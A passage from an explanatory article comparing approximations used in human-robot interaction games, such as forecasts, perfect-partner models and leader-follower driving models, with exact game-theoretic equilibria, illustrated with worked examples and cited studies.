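# Approximations that make human-robot interaction games solvable, compared with exact game-theoretic solutions

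## The interaction game and why it is rarely solved exactly

A human-robot interaction game is a mathematical model of a robot and a person who act in the same space, each with their own objective. Examples include an automated car merging in front of a driver and a robot arm handing someone a mug. In the merging example, the driver's best speed depends on where the car goes, and the car's best path depends on whether the driver slows down. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent decisions, has precise definitions of a solution. Robots seldom compute one because the calculation usually takes too long for a machine that must act several times a second, and the answer may describe the person poorly anyway. Robotics researchers therefore solve an easier problem instead. For example, they might assume that the person only reacts to the robot, or that the robot's uncertainty about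 the person will soon be resolved. The drawbacks of each simplification depend on which part of the original game it leaves out.

### The formal game

A general version of the game comes from Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, a summary of work by her group at the University of California, Berkeley. The state $x$ has a part for the world, a part for the robot and a part for the person:

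$$x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)$$

At each time step $t$ the robot takes an action $u_R^t$ and the person takes an action $u_H^t$. The two actions together determine the next state. Each player also collects a reward at every step, $r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R)$ for the robot and $r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$ for the person. The reward parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that fix what a player wants, such as a destination or a taste for fast driving, and neither player necessarily knows the other's. Over a horizon of $T$ steps the robot's rewards add up to

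$$R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_R) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_R)$$

where $x^0$ is the starting state and the bold letters stand for whole sequences of actions. The person's total $R_H$ has the same form. Because $\mathbf{u}_H$ appears inside the robot's own total, a robot with a perfectly specified objective still cannot score a plan until it has some assumption about what the person will do.

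*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) sets out nearly the same game as Dragan's, except that its players choose policies, which are rules that map states to actions, instead of sequences of actions. The players' rewards can be identical, as when two partners assemble a table, exactly opposed, or somewhere in between, as in most traffic. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) models a person near a drone as having exactly opposed rewards to the drone's, so that the drone prepares for the worst the person could do.

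### Responses, equilibria and information

In this invented example, a robot and a person reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each must either go or yield. Each cell lists the robot's payoff first.

| | Person goes | Person yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Robot yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the action or plan that serves a player best when the other player's behaviour is held fixed. For the person it is

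$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

At the crossing, the human's best response is to yield if the robot goes and to go if it yields.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

$$R_R(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H^*) \ge R_R(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*) \quad \text{and} \quad R_H(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H^*) \ge R_H(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

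for every alternative $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$. The crossing has two such pairs in which nobody randomises: the robot goes and the person yields, or the reverse. The *equilibrium gap* measures how far any other pair falls short. It is the most that a player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. If both yield, either one could gain 3 by going, so the gap is 3. If both go, it is 11.

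In a *Stackelberg*, or leader-follower, equilibrium one player commits first, knowing how the other will respond. With the robot as leader,

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R))$$

A robot that leads at the crossing goes and collects 3. A person who leads does the same.

Real interactions last longer than one move, so it matters what each player can observe before acting, and when. Game theorists call this the *information structure*. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard cases. An *open-loop plan* depends only on the starting state and the time, $u(t) = \gamma(x_0, t)$. A *feedback policy* depends on the current state, $u(t) = \gamma(x(t), t)$, so it reacts if the person stumbles or changes her mind. Many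 robots use *receding-horizon planning*, which falls between the two. They plan a few steps ahead, execute the first action and plan again from the resulting state. Replanning lets the robot react, although it may compute each plan as if neither it nor the person would react to what happens along the way.

The best-response formula also assumes a person who never errs. A common softer model is the *Boltzmann-rational* person, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

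$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_H)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches the best response. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses $\beta$ to express how much confidence an automated car places in its model of the other driver. The value of $\beta$ can change the predictions greatly. Suppose the person at the crossing can see that the robot is going, so that her payoff is 1 if she yields and −10 if she goes. With $\beta = 0.1$ the model predicts that she goes a quarter of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ about once in 60,000 times.

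The same formula lets a robot learn what a person wants. Its *belief* $b(\theta_H)$ is a probability distribution over her reward parameters, and each observed action updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H)$$

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to a driver being hurried or patient. A hurried driver goes 80% of the time, and a patient driver goes 20% of the time. After seeing the driver go once, the robot assigns an 80% probability to the driver being hurried.

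If a designer fixes a rule for the person's behaviour and treats $\theta_H$ as a hidden part of the state, the robot is the only decision-maker left. The game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a single-agent planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. An exact solution would balance acting on the robot's current belief about $\theta_H$ against taking actions that improve that belief. But Dragan notes that even POMDPs with simpler dynamics are intractable when states and actions are continuous.

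### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling the person as someone who solves the game: the computation is intractable, the game tends to have many equilibria, and people do not make everyday decisions this way. Only the computational objection weakens as computers improve.

Dynamic programming, the standard method for finding optimal feedback policies, starts at the last time step and works backwards. At every state, it goes through the possible pairs of actions, adds each pair's immediate rewards to the values already stored for the state that pair leads to, and records what both players would do and the total reward each can expect from there on. This takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must process every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe one.

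For two cars on a highway, Fisac and colleagues count eight such variables. If a designer divides each into 50 cells, the grid has $50^8$, or about $3.9 \times 10^{13}$, states, compared with 125,000 for three variables. Storing one 8-byte number for each state of the larger grid takes over 300 terabytes. The running time scales with the number of states, actions open to each player and time steps. With ten actions each, ten steps and a billion evaluations a second, the three-variable problem takes about an eighth of a second and the eight-variable problem about fifteen months. Parallel hardware can shorten the running time considerably, because each state can be updated independently of the others within a time step, but it doesn't reduce the storage needed. Adding another car described in the same detail would multiply the number of states by $50^4$.

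The problem is worse for robot arms. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that an arm with $d$ joints usually needs at least $2d$ variables, a position and a velocity for each joint. A seven-joint arm therefore usually needs at least fourteen, not counting those for the person next to it. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five dimensions for the related problem of computing which states are safe.

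Fisac and colleagues got under that limit by removing variables. On a straight highway, only the distance between the cars matters, so one variable replaces their two positions along the road. They assumed that both cars point along the lane and can change sideways speed instantly. Assuming also that the human driver stays in the left lane reduced the game to three variables on a grid of 101 × 17 × 43, or 73,831 states. Letting the driver change lanes added a fourth variable and raised the total to 226,800. They still computed both solutions in advance.

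The extra variable changed the car's strategy as well as the running time. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car that planned with three variables pulled out and passed. The car that planned with four first tailgated the slower driver, because its model included the possibility that she would move over, and it pulled out only if she did not. The three-variable game does not contain that strategy, so a designer who drops a variable to save memory may also be limiting which strategies the robot can find.

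In continuous time, a feedback Nash equilibrium must satisfy a set of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which are partial differential equations that describe the best achievable value from every state. Each player has one equation, which depends on the other players' solutions. Varga and colleagues say these equations can rarely be solved beyond low dimensions. A well-known exception is when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. The equations then reduce to matrix equations that a computer can handle, as long as the designer adds no hard limits on force, speed or distance.

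Whether an interaction game is intractable depends partly on the kind of strategy the players use. If they choose open-loop plans, the equilibrium conditions form a single system of equations and inequalities. Peters's lecture slides, *Game-Theoretic Models for Multi-Agent Interaction*, report a five-player example with 25 time steps that a standard solver finished in 35 milliseconds. Feedback policies, by contrast, must form an equilibrium from every state the players might reach, so the problem at one time step contains the whole equilibrium problem of the next, and 25 steps mean 25 nested layers. Dragan's first objection therefore holds for feedback equilibria of detailed games, but faster solvers have largely overcome it for open-loop equilibria that are only locally optimal.

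### Several equilibria and no way to choose

The crossing game takes no computing to solve, but the solution does not determine what the robot should do. In one equilibrium the robot goes, and in the other it yields. Both are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other, so efficiency cannot be used to choose between them. If the robot acts on the equilibrium in which it goes and the person acts on the one in which she goes, they collide, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

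A third equilibrium treats the players alike but works badly at a crossing. Let each player go with probability $p$. A player who goes has an expected payoff of $-10p + 3(1-p)$, and a player who yields has an expected payoff of $p$. The two are equal when $p = 3/14$, or about 21%, and at that value neither player has a reason to change. Both then go about 4.6% of the time, and both yield about 62% of the time, so neither moves. Each player's expected payoff is 0.21, well below the 1 that the yielding player gets in either of the other equilibria.

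Larger problems have the same structure. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, simulate a robot and two people crossing an open space, where each pair that meets must settle on a side to pass. They warn that costs can be very high for everyone if the players follow different equilibria. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, found several Pareto-optimal equilibria in a task where a robot and a person pick and place objects close together. Their robot estimated which equilibrium its partner was playing. Against simulated partners who were defensive, selfish or norm-following, it had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative tested. This is decent evidence that the choice of equilibrium matters in practice, though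 the simulated partners covered only the kinds of behaviour the experimenters had thought of.

This problem is less closely tied to differences in the players' rewards than Dragan's wording suggests. Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that most real problems have several equilibria even when the robot and the person want exactly the same thing. At the crossing, for example, if both players get a reward of 2 whenever exactly one of them goes, they still have to agree on which one. Different rewards do not guarantee several equilibria either. If the person is driving an ambulance and prefers to go whatever the robot does, the only equilibrium is for the person to go and the robot to yield.

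A designer can remove the ambiguity by naming a leader. If the robot leads at the crossing, it commits first and goes, and in the model, the person yields. This works only if the person sees the commitment and accepts it.

### People as players

The remaining objection is that solving the game would be a poor model of how people decide in day-to-day tasks, even with unlimited computing and a single equilibrium. Dragan makes this objection in one sentence, citing a 2002 paper by Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang on strategic reasoning in matrix games and Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) makes the milder claim that people may be unable to compute Nash strategies, particularly in repeated games. How far people depart from equilibrium play varies by task and has to be measured in experiments.

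An equilibrium strategy is a best response to a partner who plays the matching equilibrium strategy, but in general it is not guaranteed to do well against anyone else. If a person at the crossing goes half the time, whatever the robot does, a robot that randomises at the equilibrium rate of 3/14 loses about 0.36 per encounter on average, while one that always yields gains 0.5. The exact solution does worse than this simple rule because its model of the person is wrong. An approximation can therefore do better than the exact solution if its cruder model happens to be closer to the person. The equilibrium gap does not measure this, because it compares a strategy only with the equations of the stated game.

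### What "exact" can mean

An *exact treatment* computes an equilibrium of the game as stated, with its full dynamics, information and horizon. Researchers who report an exact solution have often met only some of these requirements.

The most demanding part of an exact solution is handling beliefs. In Dragan's formulation, the robot does not know $\theta_H$ and the person does not know $\theta_R$, so the robot needs a belief about the person. The person's actions depend on her own belief about the robot, so the robot also needs a belief about that belief, and the formulation sets no limit on the number of layers. Even the first layer takes a lot of computation. If a driver can have one of ten styles, the robot's belief consists of nine numbers, and an exact planner must treat each as a further dimension of the state, so the eight-variable highway problem becomes a seventeen-variable one.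 *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025) notes a lack of studies of games in which every player is learning about the others.

Interaction games are hard to solve even when the robot and the person share an objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, in which both have the same objective but only the person knows it at the start. Earlier research had found a way to solve these games with exponentially less computation than the obvious conversion to a POMDP requires, but planning over beliefs is still too slow to run while the robot is helping someone.

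Approximations give up different demands, as the following examples show.

| Method | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range planner of Fisac and colleagues | Feedback policies over 5 seconds | Five or four of the eight state variables |
| Short-range planner of Fisac and colleagues | Detailed vehicle dynamics | Reaction within the plan, and all but the next half second |
| Iterative solver used by Peters and colleagues | Feedback policies and separate objectives | Any guarantee beyond a simplified game near one trajectory |
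| Search method of Christie and Losey | Nonlinear dynamics and costs | The person's own objective, and plans that react |
| Best-response model described by Dragan | Separate objectives | The person's attempts to influence the robot |

In Fisac and colleagues' combined planner, a long-range planner estimates how the encounter will turn out from each state, and a short-range planner uses that estimate to score the end of its half-second plan. To check whether the gain came only from looking further ahead, they ran the short-range planner alone with a two-second horizon and several different starting guesses. It no longer ran in real time, and it still failed to overtake. Its plans still assumed that the driver knew the car's path in advance. This was one simulated manoeuvre, but it suggests that more computation on one part of the game does not make up for a wrong assumption in another.

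A designer makes these choices in a rough order. The model of the person comes first, since everything else is computed against it. The person may be modeled as following a forecast, cooperating, responding to the robot or playing an equilibrium. Next the designer decides whether plans may react to what happens along the way, and then how to compute them in the time available. After that, the designer decides whether the robot is unsure of the person's aims, the person is unsure of the robot's, or both. Testing comes last, and it requires real people to check whether the model was any good, because simulated people who obey the model can show only that the algorithm works.

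## Replacing the person with a forecast or a perfect partner

The least computationally demanding way to simplify an interaction game is to stop modeling the person as a decision-maker. A designer can replace her with a forecast, which fixes her path before the robot starts to plan, or with a perfect partner, whose actions the robot plans as if they were its own. In both cases, an ordinary single-agent planner can solve the remaining problem. A slightly more complex model treats the person as a decision-maker who looks only one step ahead.

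### Forecasting first and planning second

Predict-then-plan systems work in two stages. A prediction module takes the person's recent motion and outputs a future course of action $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H$. A planner then finds the robot's best path around it:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \hat{\mathbf{u}}_H)$$

The forecast does not depend on $\mathbf{u}_R$, so the person becomes a moving obstacle whose predicted path is the same whatever the robot does. The simplest forecast is that she will keep her current speed and heading. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) used a driving simulator to compare this forecast with a richer one, in which the driver pursues her own reward and believes that the robot car will hold its speed. Planning took about twice as long with the richer forecast,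 and about four times as long with a model of a driver who reacts to the car's actual plan.

A robot that plans against a forecast is playing a best response, which is half of what a Nash equilibrium requires. The other half holds only if the forecast is also the person's best response to the plan that the robot ends up choosing. A one-step game from Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, can be used to measure the difference. Two players start at the same point and choose velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$. The first wants to reach $+1$, the second wants to reach $-1$, and both want to finish half a unit apart without moving fast. The first player's cost is

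$$J_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_1^2 + (v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$$

and the second player's is the same with a goal of $-1$. At the equilibrium, $v_1 = 1/3$ and $v_2 = -1/3$. If the first player is a robot that correctly forecasts $-1/3$, it also chooses $1/3$, so predicting and then planning gives the exact answer. If it forecasts that the other player will stand still, it chooses $1/2$. Its cost is then 0.36 instead of 0.31 when the other player moves at the equilibrium velocity.

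Rabbani and colleagues write that many planning systems rely on predictions in this way. They accept that this saves computation, but object that it relaxes or abandons equilibrium reasoning, which they consider a problem when safety depends on how others react. They instead learn offline how the other player responds to each path, and make the robot's plan consistent with that response. They evaluate this method in simulated two-car racing, so they support their case against forecasting people with argument rather than data from people.

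### The frozen robot

Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. If the error in a walker's estimated sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, the error in her predicted sideways position after five seconds has a standard deviation of one metre. The band that contains her 95% of the time is about four metres wide. In a crowd these bands overlap until they cover the floor. A planner that must avoid them finds no safe path, so the robot stops or makes a long and unnecessary detour. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studies this failure, known as the freezing robot problem.

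Trautman argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows in advance exactly where each person will walk. He describes planners that seek more precise forecasts by using detailed models of each walker, and others that cap the uncertainty on the grounds that the robot will soon take new measurements. Such planners can work in sparse crowds.

In a hypothetical corridor 2.4 metres wide, three people, each 50 cm wide, walk side by side. If they are evenly spaced, the four gaps are 22.5 cm each, too narrow for a robot 50 cm wide. If they moved to one side, they would leave a 90 cm gap, but they would do so only for an approaching robot. Even an accurate forecast of how they would walk without the robot therefore omits that gap. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, a robot that planned with this kind of forecast hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

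The forecast can also be self-confirming. In the crossing game, a robot that predicts the person will go always yields, and if she waits too, neither moves. If she goes, the forecast was correct and the two have reached one of the game's equilibria. But she may have gone only because the robot waited, and by always waiting, the robot never learns whether she would have let it through.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the paths of the walkers and the robot together, using a joint probability distribution that gives higher probability to combinations in which they make room for each other. The robot takes its own path from that distribution. He compared planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. At densities close to one person per square metre, a version that allowed each walker several possible goals performed about as well as people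 steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version, and twice as often as a simpler cooperative one. The evidence for modelling cooperation is fairly strong because the tests involved real people in an ordinary setting, although it comes from a single site.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) keeps the separate forecasts, but uses the predicted pedestrian paths to work out where the robot might freeze and steer it around that zone. The detour needs spare room, which a merging car may not have. Dragan notes that cars that treat people as obstacles may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops.

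The driving simulations by Sripathy and colleagues help distinguish failures caused by a poor forecast from failures caused by ignoring how the person reacts to the robot. In one scenario, traffic cones narrowed the road ahead of two cars driving side by side. The constant-velocity forecast often failed to predict whether the human driver would go first, and the richer forecast solved the problem. In another, the robot car had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the driver behind made room. Neither forecast predicted that she would, because neither treated her behaviour as depending on what the robot car did. The researchers had programmed this simulated driver to yield, so the merging result shows that the forecasts omit her reaction, but not how often real drivers make room.

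### A partner with the same goal

The opposite simplification is to assume that the person wants exactly what the robot wants, and that both know it. The robot can then optimise both sequences of actions together:

$$(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

The robot carries out only its own half of the joint plan and computes a new plan after every step. Dragan compares the person in this model to extra degrees of freedom, like additional joints that the robot can move.

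If the robot and the person share a reward, the joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can raise the shared reward by changing only their own actions. The approximation then loses nothing, provided the person carries out her half of the same plan. If their rewards differ, the robot errs by being too aggressive, the opposite of a frozen robot's error. At the crossing, it would maximise its own payoff over both players' actions, so it would go and count on the person to yield. If she went too, each would lose 10.

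Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this model with people in an online game. The game was a two-player version of the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places. Each participant controlled an on-screen figure and worked with a simulated robot to clear five or six targets as quickly as possible. Either player could clear some targets alone, but the rest needed both players at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The two could not communicate.

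The robot computed the fastest division of the work and assumed that the participant would follow her part of it. The experiment compared three versions, which differed in when they revised the plan:

- The *Fixed* robot planned once and changed course only if its plan became unworkable, for example because the participant had already cleared its next target.
- The *Reactive* robot planned again whenever the participant reached a target.
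- The *Predictive* robot planned again while she was still on her way. For half the participants, the software told the robot which target she had chosen. For the other half, the robot inferred the target from her movement, and its guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

Liu and colleagues recruited 234 participants and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error. Each participant played 45 rounds in total, with the Fixed robot, the Reactive robot and one of the two Predictive robots. The three kinds of robot were therefore compared within subjects, and the two Predictive robots between subjects. The table gives the average differences. Its third column counts the targets that one player could clear alone, of which there were 39.

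| Comparison | Time per round | Targets cleared by the robot | Rating on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive against Fixed | 0.52 s faster | 1.2 more | 0.72 higher |
| Predictive (inferring the target) against Reactive | 0.47 s faster | 4.0 more | 0.91 higher |
| Predictive (told the target) against Reactive | 0.69 s faster | 2.3 more | 1.44 higher |

The ratings combined questions about fluency, trust, capability, the robot's contribution and how well it perceived the participant's goals. In their final rankings, participants also tended to prefer Predictive to Reactive and Reactive to Fixed. Part of the gain came from less duplicated work. The two players competed for the same single-player target 18.1% of the time with the Fixed robot, 14.6% with the Reactive robot, 8.6% with the Predictive robot that inferred the target and 1.5% with the Predictive robot that knew it.

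All the robots used the same model of the person, so the study measures how much it helps to correct that model's errors sooner, not whether a different model would do better. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more realistic one might. They also paid participants small bonuses for finishing quickly, which brought people's incentives close to the robot's. The study is therefore a good test of whether people follow an optimal plan but a poor test of whether they share the robot's goal. The size of the effects may not generalize either, because the researchers chose layouts on which they expected the Reactive and Predictive robots to perform differently.

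Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the unrealistic assumption worked. Each new plan starts from where the participant is, so an earlier mistake doesn't distort it. People may also expect a partner to plan sensibly, in which case the robot's revised plan would often match what they had in mind. The researchers left both ideas for later tests.

### A partner who looks one step ahead

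A person can share the robot's goal and still choose badly because she does not look far enough ahead. Dragan gives the example of someone who takes a mug in the most comfortable way and then has to change her grip to put it on a shelf. In the short-sighted model, the person chooses whatever gives the highest shared reward at the current step:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

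The robot still plans over the whole task, taking those choices into account. It is the leader in a leader-follower game, and because the follower ignores the future, predicting her actions takes little computation. With ten possible actions and ten steps, the robot checks ten options per step, or 100 in all, whereas a brute-force search over her complete plans would check ten billion. Her choices may not be a best response over the whole task, so the outcome may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

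In this constructed example, a robot can hold out a mug to a person in either of two orientations, each of which allows her two grasps. The costs measure her discomfort, first when she takes the mug and then when she puts it down.

| Robot's orientation | Person's grasp | Cost at handover | Cost at goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
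| 2 | D | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A planner that assumes a perfect partner picks orientation 1 because it predicts that the person will use grasp B, for a total cost of 5. A short-sighted person instead uses grasp A, which feels better at the handover, and the total cost is 10. A planner that models this short-sightedness predicts that choice and picks orientation 2. The person then uses grasp C, for a total cost of 6.

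Orientation 2 is also the safer choice if the designer is unsure how far ahead people look, because its cost is 6 whichever grasp the person uses. If she is short-sighted with probability $p$, orientation 1 has an expected cost of $5 + 5p$, so it is better only when $p$ is below 20%. The problem arises even if she is not perfectly consistent. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ who considers only the handover cost would use grasp A about 88% of the time, which gives orientation 1 an expected cost of about 9.4.

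Dragan describes a study that applied this model to a real handover, in which participants took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal location. The robot chose its grip so that the person's easiest grasp at the handover would also work well at the goal. This led to better grasps, both in simulation and with participants. The robot influenced people without instructions, by changing which grasps were available and how comfortable each was.

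The result depends on the formula for comfort. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, acknowledge that they had simply written down a cost that seemed reasonable. A lower value of that cost does not by itself show that a person was more comfortable. In the follow-up, the robot learned the cost from the way people took objects. The researchers modelled discomfort as the weighted squared distance between the arm's joint angles $q$ and a neutral posture $q^*$:

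$$C(q) = (q - q^*)^\top W (q - q^*)$$

The weights in $W$ allow some joints to matter more than others. In simulations with a two-joint arm, a robot that chose handovers to reveal the cost learned it faster than one that always offered the handover it currently estimated to be most comfortable. The second robot failed to learn the joint weights even after many handovers, although those handovers caused less discomfort.

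This learning method assumes that people are short-sighted and tend to choose whatever is comfortable at the handover. If someone accepts an awkward grasp because she is thinking ahead to the shelf, the robot will wrongly infer that she finds that posture comfortable. A designer who is unsure how far ahead people look could avoid some of these errors by collecting the training data in handovers where the person has no later goal.

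### When replanning comes too late

Replanning works well in the game used by Liu and colleagues because a robot that heads for the wrong target loses only a little time and can turn around. In the mug example, the mistake becomes visible only after the person has taken the mug with grasp A. Even if the robot replans then, it can do little except ask her to change her grip.

Replanning generally repairs a wrong assumption if the robot can detect the error and undo its action before the harm occurs. Suppose an automated car pulls in 10 metres ahead of a driver who is closing at 5 metres per second, on the assumption that she will brake. If she doesn't, they collide in two seconds. If steering back out takes 1.5 seconds, the car has half a second to detect that she is not braking. Planning ten times a second helps only if the sensor data show within that half second whether she is braking.

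Replanning may not free a frozen robot, even with plenty of time. Each new plan uses another forecast in which nobody makes way, so the robot can stay stuck until the crowd moves for some other reason. The robot needs a different model of the person, because more recent measurements don't change that assumption.

Sripathy and colleagues built a planner that changes models during an encounter. It normally uses a forecast that takes little computation, and switches to the model of a reactive driver when the estimated gain in reward outweighs the extra computing time. The researchers tested it from 30 starting positions in each scenario. In the bottleneck and merging scenarios, its rewards were close to those of the best model, with much less computation. When they tuned it to save more computation, it switched later and its rewards fell. The loss was larger in a third scenario, where the robot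 car had to make space for another driver to enter its lane. The planner uses a single time step to estimate the benefit of switching, so it can undervalue a manoeuvre like this, where the benefit comes only after the other driver has moved over.

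## Assuming the person responds to the robot's plan

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model in which a human driver sees the automated car's plan, takes it as fixed and does whatever best serves her own objective. Unlike a forecast, the model accounts for her reaction to the car, and it drops the perfect-partner model's assumption that she shares the car's goal. The car can work out how she would respond to each plan it is considering, and choose the one that turns out best for it. This replaces the two-player game with one optimisation problem nested inside another.

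### The driver's problem inside the car's problem

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) derives the model from the full game with three simplifications. The car learns the driver's reward parameters in advance and then treats them as known. It plans over a short, receding horizon. Finally, the driver extrapolates the car's recent movements into a plan and computes her best response to that plan, rather than solving a game.

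The driver's reward function comes from demonstrations in a driving simulator. Sadigh uses inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the recorded driving close to optimal, and applies the same estimate to every driver. She also assumes that the plan the driver extrapolates is the car's actual plan, on the grounds that over a short horizon a driver can tell where the car is going. The car's problem is then

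$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\Big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)\Big)$$

The inner maximisation is over the driver's actions and the outer one is over the car's. Engineers call such a system underactuated because the car controls its own steering and speed directly but can influence the driver's only through her reactions to it.

This is a leader-follower problem with the car as leader. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* that naming a leader avoids an infinite regress in which each player's choice depends on the other's. But the model leaves out much of the original game. The driver never tries to influence the car, neither player learns what the other wants, and both choose open-loop plans that end at a short horizon.

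### How the car computes its influence

The car improves its plan by making small changes that raise its reward. Each change affects the reward in two ways, which the chain rule separates:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}}_{\text{influence term}}$$

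The direct term is the effect of the change if the driver's actions stay the same, and the influence term is the effect of her reaction. Software can calculate two of the three derivatives on the right from the formula for the car's reward. The third, $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^* / \partial \mathbf{u}_R$, is the slope of the driver's response. It is harder to find because $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula.

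Sadigh finds the slope by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change in her actions can raise her reward, so

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big) = 0$$

This equation holds for every plan the car might choose, so its derivative with respect to $\mathbf{u}_R$ is also zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = 0$$

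Solving for the slope gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The matrix in brackets measures how quickly the driver's reward falls as she moves away from her best action. The other matrix measures how much the car's plan changes which action is best for her. A driver who strongly prefers her current speed will therefore change it only slightly in response to the car's plan.

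The formula saves much computation. A plan with five steps, each with a steering and an acceleration command, has ten numbers. Estimating the slope by trial and error would mean changing each number slightly and solving the driver's problem ten more times. With the formula, the car solves her problem once, then solves a system of ten linear equations for each number in its plan. All ten systems have the same matrix. The car must still solve her problem for every new plan it evaluates. Sadigh uses L-BFGS, a standard method for finding a local optimum, and describes the result as close to real time.

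The derivation assumes that the driver's reward is smooth and that no limit restricts her choice. If she is already braking as hard as she can, a slightly more aggressive plan from the car won't make her brake harder, so the true slope of her response is zero. The formula also misses sudden switches. A driver who is almost indifferent between braking and speeding up may switch after a tiny change in the car's plan, but the slope describes only small adjustments to whichever she is currently doing.

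### A two-driver example

In this constructed example, a robot car and a person approach a merge. The robot chooses how assertively to drive, $u$, and the person chooses $v$. Each prefers a value of 3, but assertive driving by one makes assertive driving more costly for the other. Their costs, where lower is better, are

$$J_R = (u-3)^2 + uv, \qquad J_H = (v-3)^2 + uv$$

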